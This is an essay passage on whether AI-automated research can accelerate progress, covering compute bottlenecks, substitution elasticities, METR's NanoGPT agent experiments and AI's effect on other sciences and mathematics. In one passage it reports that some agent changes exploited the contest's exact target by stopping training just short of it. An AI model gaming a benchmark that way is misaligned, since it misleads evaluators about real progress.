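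AI may also speed up some parts of research at first but soon stop producing gains there. In METR's tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, AI agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it matches what researchers have often noticed informally.

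Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration in progress a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the cost of that process, overall efficiency would at most double. Progress would look explosive for a while, then return to the pace of the other process. A few quarters of rapid gains on tasks that computers can score would therefore be weak evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

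The distinction between automation and acceleration also applies to forecasts. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 8 per cent. The two kinds of forecast could both be right, because if r is below one, an AI system could build its successor without human help and still take longer than its makers took to build it.

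## Experiments, computing power and tasks that remain with people

A laboratory with a million AI workers would still need computing power to test their ideas. If its chips can run 1,000 experiments a month, extra workers can design those experiments better but can't run more of them. How much research they add depends on how well thinking can replace testing. A shortage of people could also limit research if some of the work still needs human judgement.

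### How well thinking can replace testing

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power, and laboratories respond by using more computing power per researcher. The amount per researcher rises by a factor of 2^σ, so σ is 2 if they use four times as much and 0.5 if they use about 1.4 times as much. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

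The standard formula combines research labour L and experimental compute K into research effort S:

S = [a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, and a is computing power's initial share of research spending. When σ is 1, the formula becomes S = K^a L^(1−a). Doubling both inputs always doubles research effort.

Suppose computing power takes two-thirds of the budget, and labour rises 100-fold while the stock of chips stays the same.

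1. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and 100^0.5 is 10. Research effort becomes (2/3 + 10/3)^2, or 16.
2. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and 100^(−1) is 0.01. Research effort becomes 1/(2/3 + 0.01/3), or 1.49.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 times | No limit |
| 1 | 4.6 times | No limit |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.49 times | 1.5 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

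When σ is 0.5, the first 100-fold increase in labour brings nearly all the gain that more labour can bring. If researchers duplicate each other's work, the pace of progress rises by less than research effort does.

### What the laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the mix of people and chips that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek chose between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company buys the cheapest mix for the research it wants to do. The mix should then respond to the price of chips relative to wages, and the strength of the response gives σ.

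The estimate was made with two different measures of computing input. The first is all the computing power a laboratory uses for research. The second is how many experiments that computing power can support at close to the size of the largest models. If research computing power grows tenfold while the largest model comes to need 100 times as much, the laboratory's input rises tenfold by the first measure but falls to a tenth by the second.

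| Data used | σ, all research compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main estimates lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is 2.58, 100 times the labour would raise research effort 20-fold, but if σ is zero, the extra labour would not raise it at all without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu also show that if σ is below one, AI progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next one easier, which they find fairly implausible.

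The estimates differ because they use prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and laboratories devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, laboratories were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

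Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. The first has better data. However, accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if total computing power were the correct measure. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but one check lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of one.

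The data on research compute are the weakest. Laboratories don't publish yearly figures, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute always equals a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong fraction wouldn't distort the estimates if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable because a constant fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. With only four companies and so few years, better statistical methods could not make up for the missing data.

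### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

If small experiments can predict what works in large models, a shortage of near-frontier experiments matters much less. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible now than a decade ago. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but there is no clear sign that it did.

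This is good evidence against a σ of zero, but measured progress may overstate what small experiments can discover, because part of it comes from older methods that save more computation as models get larger. Josephson (2025) also reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that most improve large models take the most computing power to find and validate.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computation needed for experiments at a fixed level of capability. If training a model of that capability takes half the computation, the same chips can train twice as many such models. For these experiments, both inputs to research grow with algorithmic efficiency, which removes the bottleneck caused by a fixed input. The number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase, however, because the same discovery also lets developers train a more capable model on the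 largest cluster, which moves the frontier up.

More thinking could also reduce the number of failed experiments. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model and found about 20 that helped. A researcher with perfect foresight would have needed only one thirty-fifth as many experiments. Real foresight is much worse, but the example gives a rough upper limit on how far better selection could reduce the number of experiments.

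Forethought expresses this limit as the maximum speed-up in algorithmic progress that unlimited labour could produce with today's chips. If labour and computing power start with equal weights, the maximum is twofold for a σ of 0.5, fourfold for 0.67 and 32-fold for 0.83. Estimates of σ from other industries imply a maximum between about 2 and 100. Forethought considers anything below 10 implausible for AI research, because a laboratory with unlimited talent could improve every part of its software and stop unpromising tests early. It therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

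That range comes from reasoning and conversations with AI researchers rather than from measurement. Even if the maximum gain is high, getting close to it takes a very large increase in labour. At a σ of 0.83, where the maximum is 32-fold, 100 times the labour makes research about 6 times as productive, and a million times the labour makes it 24 times as productive.

Forethought's stronger point is that estimates from other industries typically come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and that they describe adding more workers, not better ones. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. This is thin evidence, but the industrial estimates don't cover such a change at all. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress could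 increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that economists have learned most of what they can from existing data. Their example is OpenAI's growth since late 2022, which gives a return to research, r, of about 1, but staff and computing power both grew in that period. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is one and chips stay fixed, the return must be multiplied by labour's share of the budget, which is a third, and it drops to about 0.3.

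Under that assumption, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate without more chips. With research effort tripling each year, this would require algorithmic efficiency to grow more than 27-fold a year. That rate is far above most estimates, although it lies within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50. But it is plausible that efficiency gains also reduce the computing power needed for the necessary experiments. In that case the threefold reduction doesn't apply, and the forecast could reverse.

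Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment:

- Train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much progress comes from better data.
- Give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare the improvements they find.
- Test whether algorithms that work in small models keep their advantage in large ones.

The second would address substitution most directly. Suppose similar teams do the same kind of research, but some get only a tenth of the usual computing power. With the budget shares used above, the research effort of the teams with less computing power would fall to 30 per cent of normal if σ is 2, 22 per cent if it is 1, 14 per cent if it is 0.5 and 10 per cent if it is 0. These differences are large enough to matter but could be hard to detect, because one lucky idea can transform a team's results.

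Testing an algorithm at the size of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one of them, so very few organisations could do it. Outsiders could still learn something by checking whether major advances come mainly from the laboratories with the most chips or from the same few researchers wherever they work.

### When nine-tenths of the tasks are free

The argument about chips also applies to human work. Charles Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though the computer does them almost instantly.

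Economists call such remaining tasks weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. They cite Benjamin Jones (2025), who similarly argues that bottlenecks in research and development may hold back growth even as AI automates much of the work.

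If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks for free and research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, research output can grow tenfold at most. To reach that limit, all the researchers must move to the remaining tenth and be as good at it as the people already doing it. If 100 researchers were spread evenly over ten tasks, only ten of them did the remaining task before. If that task is choosing which ideas to pursue, and only those ten have the judgement for it, research doesn't speed up at all, because the extra work produced by the other nine tasks has to wait for them.

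Even if all 100 people can do the last task left to people, once they have all moved to it, research grows only as fast as their output on that task. Hiring 5 per cent more people then raises research by 5 per cent, while making the AI faster adds nothing.

The limit is higher if tasks can partly replace each other. In Tadepalli's model, it is the inverse of the share of tasks left to people, raised to the power 1/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks rather than between labour and chips.

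| Share of tasks made free | Maximum research, fixed proportions | Maximum research, σ of 0.5 between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the limit by as much as automating the first 90 per cent did. The best reply to the weak-links argument is therefore that AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would then take off, and disagree with the optimists mainly about how soon. In their simulation, US growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if automation continues its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

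These dates depend on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked a version of ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, and they call the measurement heroic. The dates also cover the whole economy, including farms and factories. AI researchers work almost entirely at computers, so machines might take over their tasks much sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the dispute to how seriously economists take weak links.

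A laboratory can also reorganise its work so that it relies less on tasks few people can do. For example, if only a few people can judge research proposals, it could pursue many more of them and judge them by their test results. That would save human attention but use more chips, so it helps only if chips are not the tighter limit.

### Agents that pick the low apples

Some AI systems already find improvements that human experts had missed, without replacing the experts. Cunningham and Shetty explain this by picturing the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples in an orchard. A cheap robot quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the high ones, which are the improvements that need a deeper idea.

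In the model, agents can reach a share h of the apples, while people can reach them all. If x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and p and q are the rates at which they find apples, the share still on the tree is

h e^(−p·x_H − q·x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−p·x_H)

The first term represents the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose, for illustration, that agents can reach 30 per cent of the apples and pick those ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with p at 0.1 and q at 1 for each $1,000.

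| Amount spent | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $3,000 | 29% | 26% |
| $5,000 | 30% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

Agents do more than people on a small budget but less on a large one. A sensible laboratory would therefore spend about the first $1,350 on agents and the rest on people. The agents would pick 22 per cent of the apples for that money, which would cost about $2,500 with people alone. Spending another $1,350 on agents would add only 6 percentage points, so running an agent twice isn't equivalent to hiring two people.

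Each new generation of AI models then produces a jump in progress rather than a permanently faster pace. When people resume work, each dollar spent removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as before. In the usual models of research, by contrast, AI either makes researchers faster or adds to their number.

Results from the contest to train NanoGPT as quickly as possible fit the model. AI systems contributed speed-ups of roughly 1 per cent each, mostly by applying standard programming techniques. Human contestants invented Muon, a new method for adjusting an AI model during training, which cut training time by 21 per cent and has since been adopted by developers of much larger AI models. But the theoretical model doesn't specify the limit of what agents can do. The evidence is also loose, since Cunningham and Shetty put the value of agents' optimizations in March 2026 at about a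 week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another.

Better AI models may also be able to find harder improvements before the easy ones run out. If the improvements each generation finds make the next generation capable enough, progress becomes self-sustaining. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current models' ability, which nobody can know in advance. This account also leaves out researchers who use AI as a tool, and new human discoveries that create more easy improvements for AI agents to find.

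### What $10,000 of agent research bought

METR (2026) looked for this pattern in the same contest, in which people train the model to a fixed prediction error on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes, setting 82 successive records.

METR gave six AI models the code behind record 78, which took about 86 seconds, and let each work on it alone with 32 chips. Each run could last up to five days and cost up to $10,000 for the AI model and its experiments. METR then repeated the timings because training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that only look faster.

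METR's figure of $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement made by people is based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's estimates of how long each contribution took. Both sources gave roughly 16 hours of work, which METR valued at $150 an hour. The figure leaves out the earlier research the contestants drew on. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people would achieve equal improvements.

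GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speed-up that held up when the timings were repeated. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1 per cent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a 4 per cent speed-up.

The contest's maintainer judged that about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. He described most of them as "fiddling with knobs", though he praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data. Other changes exploited the contest's exact target, for instance by stopping part of the training just before the model reached it.

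The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The finding that the agents' progress flattened is more reliable than any of these dollar figures. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, and METR expects that a better set-up would make the experiments cheaper. Agents would then reach their limit sooner, but METR doubts that the limit would rise much.

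The human contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them told METR that progress was limited by ideas rather than computing power. For models this small, good ideas seem to have saved a lot of computing power. This may not hold for large models, where one test can cost millions of dollars.

The study also gives an unusual estimate of depletion. People needed about the same working time for each 1 per cent improvement while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which implies a β near zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the underlying estimates of working time are poor. The contestants thought that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their experience and tools had improved enough to compensate.

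Agents can get further with more spending. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* reported about 10,000 experiments by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a related contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2 per cent, using 14,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the chips alone would cost $35,000.

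METR tested agents working alone, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* calls this perhaps the study's biggest limitation, since researchers usually work with AI. Newer models may also do better. The same article notes that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.2 per cent on a test of learning by trial and error, compared with 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Repeating METR's study could show whether that ability helps with training algorithms.

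### Revenue that buys more chips

Computing power is the tightest bottleneck when the number of chips is fixed, but AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more of them. Even a modest increase in chips makes a large difference when labour and computing power are complements. With a σ of 0.5, 100 times the labour raises research effort by only 49 per cent. If experimental compute also grows 3.3-fold, as the world's AI computing capacity recently has each year, research effort rises 4.9-fold. The extra chips alone would raise it 1.9-fold. Abundant AI labour can therefore make additional chips much more valuable, which gives laboratories a stronger reason to buy them.

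Buying more computing power takes time, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of electricity and capital could slow it. Progress that relies on more computing power could be very fast, but it couldn't compress years of work into a few weeks, because factories and power plants take longer than that to build. If human judgement is the scarce input, more chips help only if the laboratory can use them to test ideas that people would otherwise have to assess.

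## AI researchers in the other sciences

An AI laboratory runs most of its experiments on chips, so it can run more by buying more chips. But a biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and a drug company has to wait to see whether patients recover. Whether AI makes discoveries cheaper in such fields depends on how much of the work is thinking and how many tests better thinking can make unnecessary.

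### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it more likely than not that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The decade would begin soon after AI systems can do as much research as all human researchers together, which they expect within twenty years. They apply the idea production function to the whole economy, with a duplication parameter λ of 0.75 and a depletion parameter β of 2.4, and calculate how much research effort this would take:

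1. Research effort normally grows by about 4 per cent a year. Technology then improves by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 per cent a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century.
2. Making progress ten times as fast at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5, times the research effort.
3. Effort must then grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4 to offset the faster depletion, which multiplies it by another 29 over ten years.
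4. Together, the two increases come to about 620-fold.

Effort can't jump 21.5-fold overnight. For a smoother rise, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would have to double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in ten years. Solving the equation for steady exponential growth gives 2.2 times a year, or 2,700-fold over the same period.

Because the exponent is 0.75, they also equate 100 times the research effort in one year with only about 30 times the speed (100^0.75 is 31.6). In that year, the enlarged workforce would achieve what the present one would achieve in about 30 years if it never grew. Since the workforce ordinarily does grow, this amounts to about 22 years of ordinary progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that λ could be closer to one for AI, because Ekerdt and Wu's results imply that falling ability explains part of the apparent duplication among human researchers. This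 argument does not cover duplication among copies of one model.

They expect far more research effort than the calculation requires. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year even though training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. That is a ten-million-fold increase over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress. The scenario includes a 10,000-fold rise in algorithmic efficiency, so it assumes that depletion within AI research stays manageable.

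### Where physical work enters

The calculation so far treats research as purely cognitive work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse add a version in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive work and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of US R&D spending. If P stays fixed, the initial jump in cognitive work has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and later growth has to be 43 per cent faster. The total requirement rises from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. With steady exponential growth it would be about 80,000-fold, still far below ten million.

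This conclusion depends on the equation's form, which sets the elasticity of substitution σ to one. A lower σ caps research effort, as it does when chips are fixed. The table uses MacAskill and Moorhouse's other numbers, under the assumption that cognitive work is unlimited from the first day while physical inputs stay fixed.

| σ between cognitive and physical inputs | Maximum research effort | Ordinary years of progress in ten years |
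|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.9 | 51,000 times | 231 |
| 0.8 | 123 times | 83 |
| 0.7 | 17 times | 41 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 18 |

With fixed laboratories, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if σ is above about 0.82. Nobody has measured σ for science as a whole, and it surely differs between theoretical physics and drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a variant in which the work that people can do in parallel gradually runs out. In that variant, a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for depletion, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

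Their main reply is that physical inputs would not stay fixed. Experiments would become more valuable, so companies would build more laboratories. People whose mental work AI had replaced could run experiments under its direction, and robots could later take over. Simulations could replace some tests, and AI systems could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into choosing the most informative experiments. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but it is weaker on timing, because building laboratories and training people to use them could take much of the decade.

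MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for a lack of progress in medicine. But an improvement in a product raises national productivity in proportion to how much people spend on that product, and a field whose products become very cheap may shrink as a share of the economy. They acknowledge this problem, which is the weak-links argument applied to whole industries.

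### Faster theory

The economics writer Noah Smith is similarly optimistic in a 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion. He argues that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers, relieves the burden of knowledge and can carry methods from one discipline to another. He expects a golden age lasting at least a few decades, though he acknowledges that diminishing returns may end it and that people may still have to do some essential task.

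Smith thinks AI will shorten the step from experimental results to theory by at least a factor of ten. But he also says that step was typically short already. Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA about a year after they had the necessary data. If theory takes a fifth of a research project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 82 per cent as long as before.

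In one of his examples, OpenAI used thousands of AI agents to examine a dataset on how disrupting individual genes affects cells in the mouse brain. The company estimated that people would have needed months to a year for the same analysis. The agents reproduced earlier human findings and found new leads, but biologists still have to test the proposed mechanisms in further experiments.

### What scientists who use AI publish

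Scientists have used simpler forms of AI for decades, which gives some evidence about its effects. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, and it identified 310,957 of the papers (0.75 per cent) as using AI. Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

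Selection probably inflates these differences. Suppose AI has no effect on productivity and every paper has a 1 per cent chance of using it. A scientist with 30 papers then has a 26 per cent chance of having used AI at least once, while one with three papers has a 3 per cent chance. If one AI paper counts someone as an AI user, users will have more papers on average than other scientists, even though AI did not raise their output. Well-funded and ambitious researchers may also adopt new tools first.

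Hao and colleagues partly address this by comparing scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remains, but they say they cannot fully identify cause and effect. Most of the papers also used older methods, such as programs that classify images, so the threefold figure is a poor guide to what AI agents will do.

A more recent estimate is much lower. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 2.1 million preprints, which found that researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 per cent, depending on field and background. The gains were largest in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, so much of the benefit seems to come from faster writing.

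A faster writer can publish more papers without finding out anything more, by splitting one experiment into three papers or reporting results that nobody needed. Castellacci and colleagues describe what Kapoor and Narayanan call a production-progress gap, in which publications have grown enormously in number over the past century while measures of breakthroughs have stayed flat. The preprint study also found that more complex prose no longer went with better research in manuscripts written with language models. Citations are a better measure than paper counts, but they depend on how many people work on a subject as well as on how much it matters.

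The evidence that AI has failed to produce more breakthroughs is also weak. Castellacci and colleagues rely partly on studies from 2011, 2020 and 2023, which are too early to measure the effect of current AI. The available data show that scientists who use AI write more, but not how much more they discover.

### Do AI users crowd together?

Hao and colleagues also measured how widely research topics vary. They represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured the spread of a batch of papers as the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. This distance was 4.63 per cent smaller in the median batch of AI papers than in batches of other papers, and it was smaller for AI papers in more than 70 per cent of some 200 subfields.

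This is a difference in spread between two groups of papers. It doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost nearly a twentieth of its topics, because there were too few AI papers to have that much effect. The best explanation Hao and colleagues found for the difference is that researchers apply AI where large datasets already exist and neglect questions for which someone would first have to collect the data. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another, which makes it easier for two teams to do the same work without knowing it.

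Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested what happens when AI systems propose research themselves, rather than only analysing data for questions people have chosen. They chose 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power, and repeatedly gave an AI system five related papers as a starting point. They used five language models and five set-ups, which ranged from a single request to a tournament in which agents criticised and ranked each other's proposals. All but the simplest set-up could search for further papers published by that time. Tang and Yang always told the systems to propose novel ideas, and the systems produced 219,655 usable ones.

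Tang and Yang then compared these ideas with papers by people, using the same kind of map of meanings.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between items in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, the score of the most similar human papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

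Only 10.5 per cent of the AI ideas included a question that was missing from the starting papers, while 90.4 per cent included a new method. Tang and Yang conclude that current agents are better suited to "local elaboration" than to broad exploration.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human papers in the last three rows only had to cite one of the five starting papers, and a paper may cite another in passing while covering a different subject. An idea built from all five will naturally stay closer to them. Four of the five models were also small and open. The fifth, GPT-5.4, matched people on the citation score, but its ideas were even more alike than the other models'. Tang and Yang did not test any of the ideas, so their results are more about how varied the ideas are than how good they are.

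The narrowness matters for λ because if a thousand agents start from the same papers and settle on similar proposals, they duplicate much of their work. Using several models would help only a little, because the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, still below the human figure. A laboratory could probably reduce duplication more by giving its agents different starting points, which would make their tendency to stay close to the source less harmful.

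### Too many ideas to test

Even a varied supply of ideas makes discoveries only slightly cheaper if testing is the main expense. Suppose that coming up with a drug candidate costs $1 million, testing it costs $9 million, and one candidate in ten works. Each success then costs $100 million. If AI supplies candidates for free, a success still costs $90 million. If AI instead doubles the share of candidates that work, the cost drops to $50 million. AI therefore has to choose better candidates or make testing cheaper to have a large effect.

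In a survey of 637 scientists, about 44 per cent said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 per cent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech published the survey in September 2026, together with an analysis of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models. Hall summarises the results in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

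Checking also uses up part of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the time saved on checking its output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. The survey recruited people through online panels and may include too many frequent AI users. It also doesn't show that experiments have slowed, since a backlog grows whenever ideas arrive faster.

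Companies see little benefit from AI at the laboratory bench so far. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by the Pistoia Alliance. When asked where AI delivers value, 54 per cent named regulatory documents, 21 per cent research analysis, 13 per cent automated workflows and experiments, and 1 per cent the wet laboratory, where people handle chemicals and living material. The answers add up to less than 100 per cent, so respondents may have had to choose a single area. If so, some who chose another area may also see value in the wet laboratory.

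Early signs suggest that AI can improve the choice of experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates himself, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. In tests on human liver cells, Peltz's drugs showed no benefit, but two of the agent's blocked scarring. With so few drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of five drugs work, a random choice of three will include both 30% of the time. Drugs that work on cells can also fail in patients.

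In another of Google DeepMind's examples, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest a hypothesis about antibiotic resistance that a team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out. The agent ranked it first among its five suggestions. Starting with the hypothesis would have saved the team years, but someone would still have had to show that it was right.

Automated laboratories could make the tests cheaper, though they cannot make cells grow faster. At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots carry out experiments while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* cautions that this speed does not guarantee reliable results. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder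 to automate. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, notes that they are expensive and suit only some fields.

### Mathematics and the supply of open problems

Mathematics doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments, because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can write its argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step. If laboratories are holding back the other sciences, AI should help mathematics first, and it has. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research problems whose solutions they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind's Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result. Another of the company's agents, AlphaEvolve, helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve open problems from the list Paul Erdős left.

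A success rate of six in ten doesn't measure the resources used to produce each proof. Proofs that people cannot follow may also be worth less to them. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than mathematicians can review them. Formal checking establishes that a theorem is true, but people still have to understand why before they can teach it or decide what to study next.

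In September 2026, Tao warned of a different shortage. In remarks reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), he wrote that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and could become scarce. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem, he wrote, can set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising directions to themselves, which would damage a centuries-old tradition of open science.

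Research productivity may fall because AI solves problems faster than people pose them, which would look like depletion. Suppose mathematicians have 1,000 good open problems, and each year they pose 50 new ones and solve 50. If AI raises the number solved to 300 a year, the stock shrinks by 250 a year and runs out after four years. From then on, mathematicians and AI can solve only the 50 new problems that people pose each year. Solutions per unit of research effort would drop by five-sixths even if no problem had become harder.

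This shortage, which β does not measure, arises because posing good questions did not speed up. Mathematicians could end it by posing more of them. AI systems might help, but Tang and Yang found that agents almost always kept the existing research question in mathematics and the natural sciences. No program can yet settle whether a question was worth asking, although programs can check whether a proof is correct.

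Tao has a different concern, about unfinished projects. A mathematician who spends years on a problem may develop methods that matter more than the answer and train students along the way. If an AI system supplies the answer in a day, those by-products may never appear, and each solved problem would contribute less to later research. But new proofs can also suggest new questions to replace those that have been solved.

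An experiment could distinguish a shortage of questions from depletion. Each year, mathematicians could write new problems, aiming for the same level of interest, and record the cost of solving each one with the same AI system. Level costs would suggest a shortage of questions if old lists were running out, while rising costs on the new problems would be evidence of depletion. Rising costs on an old list alone would prove little, because the remaining problems are the ones AI has already failed to solve.
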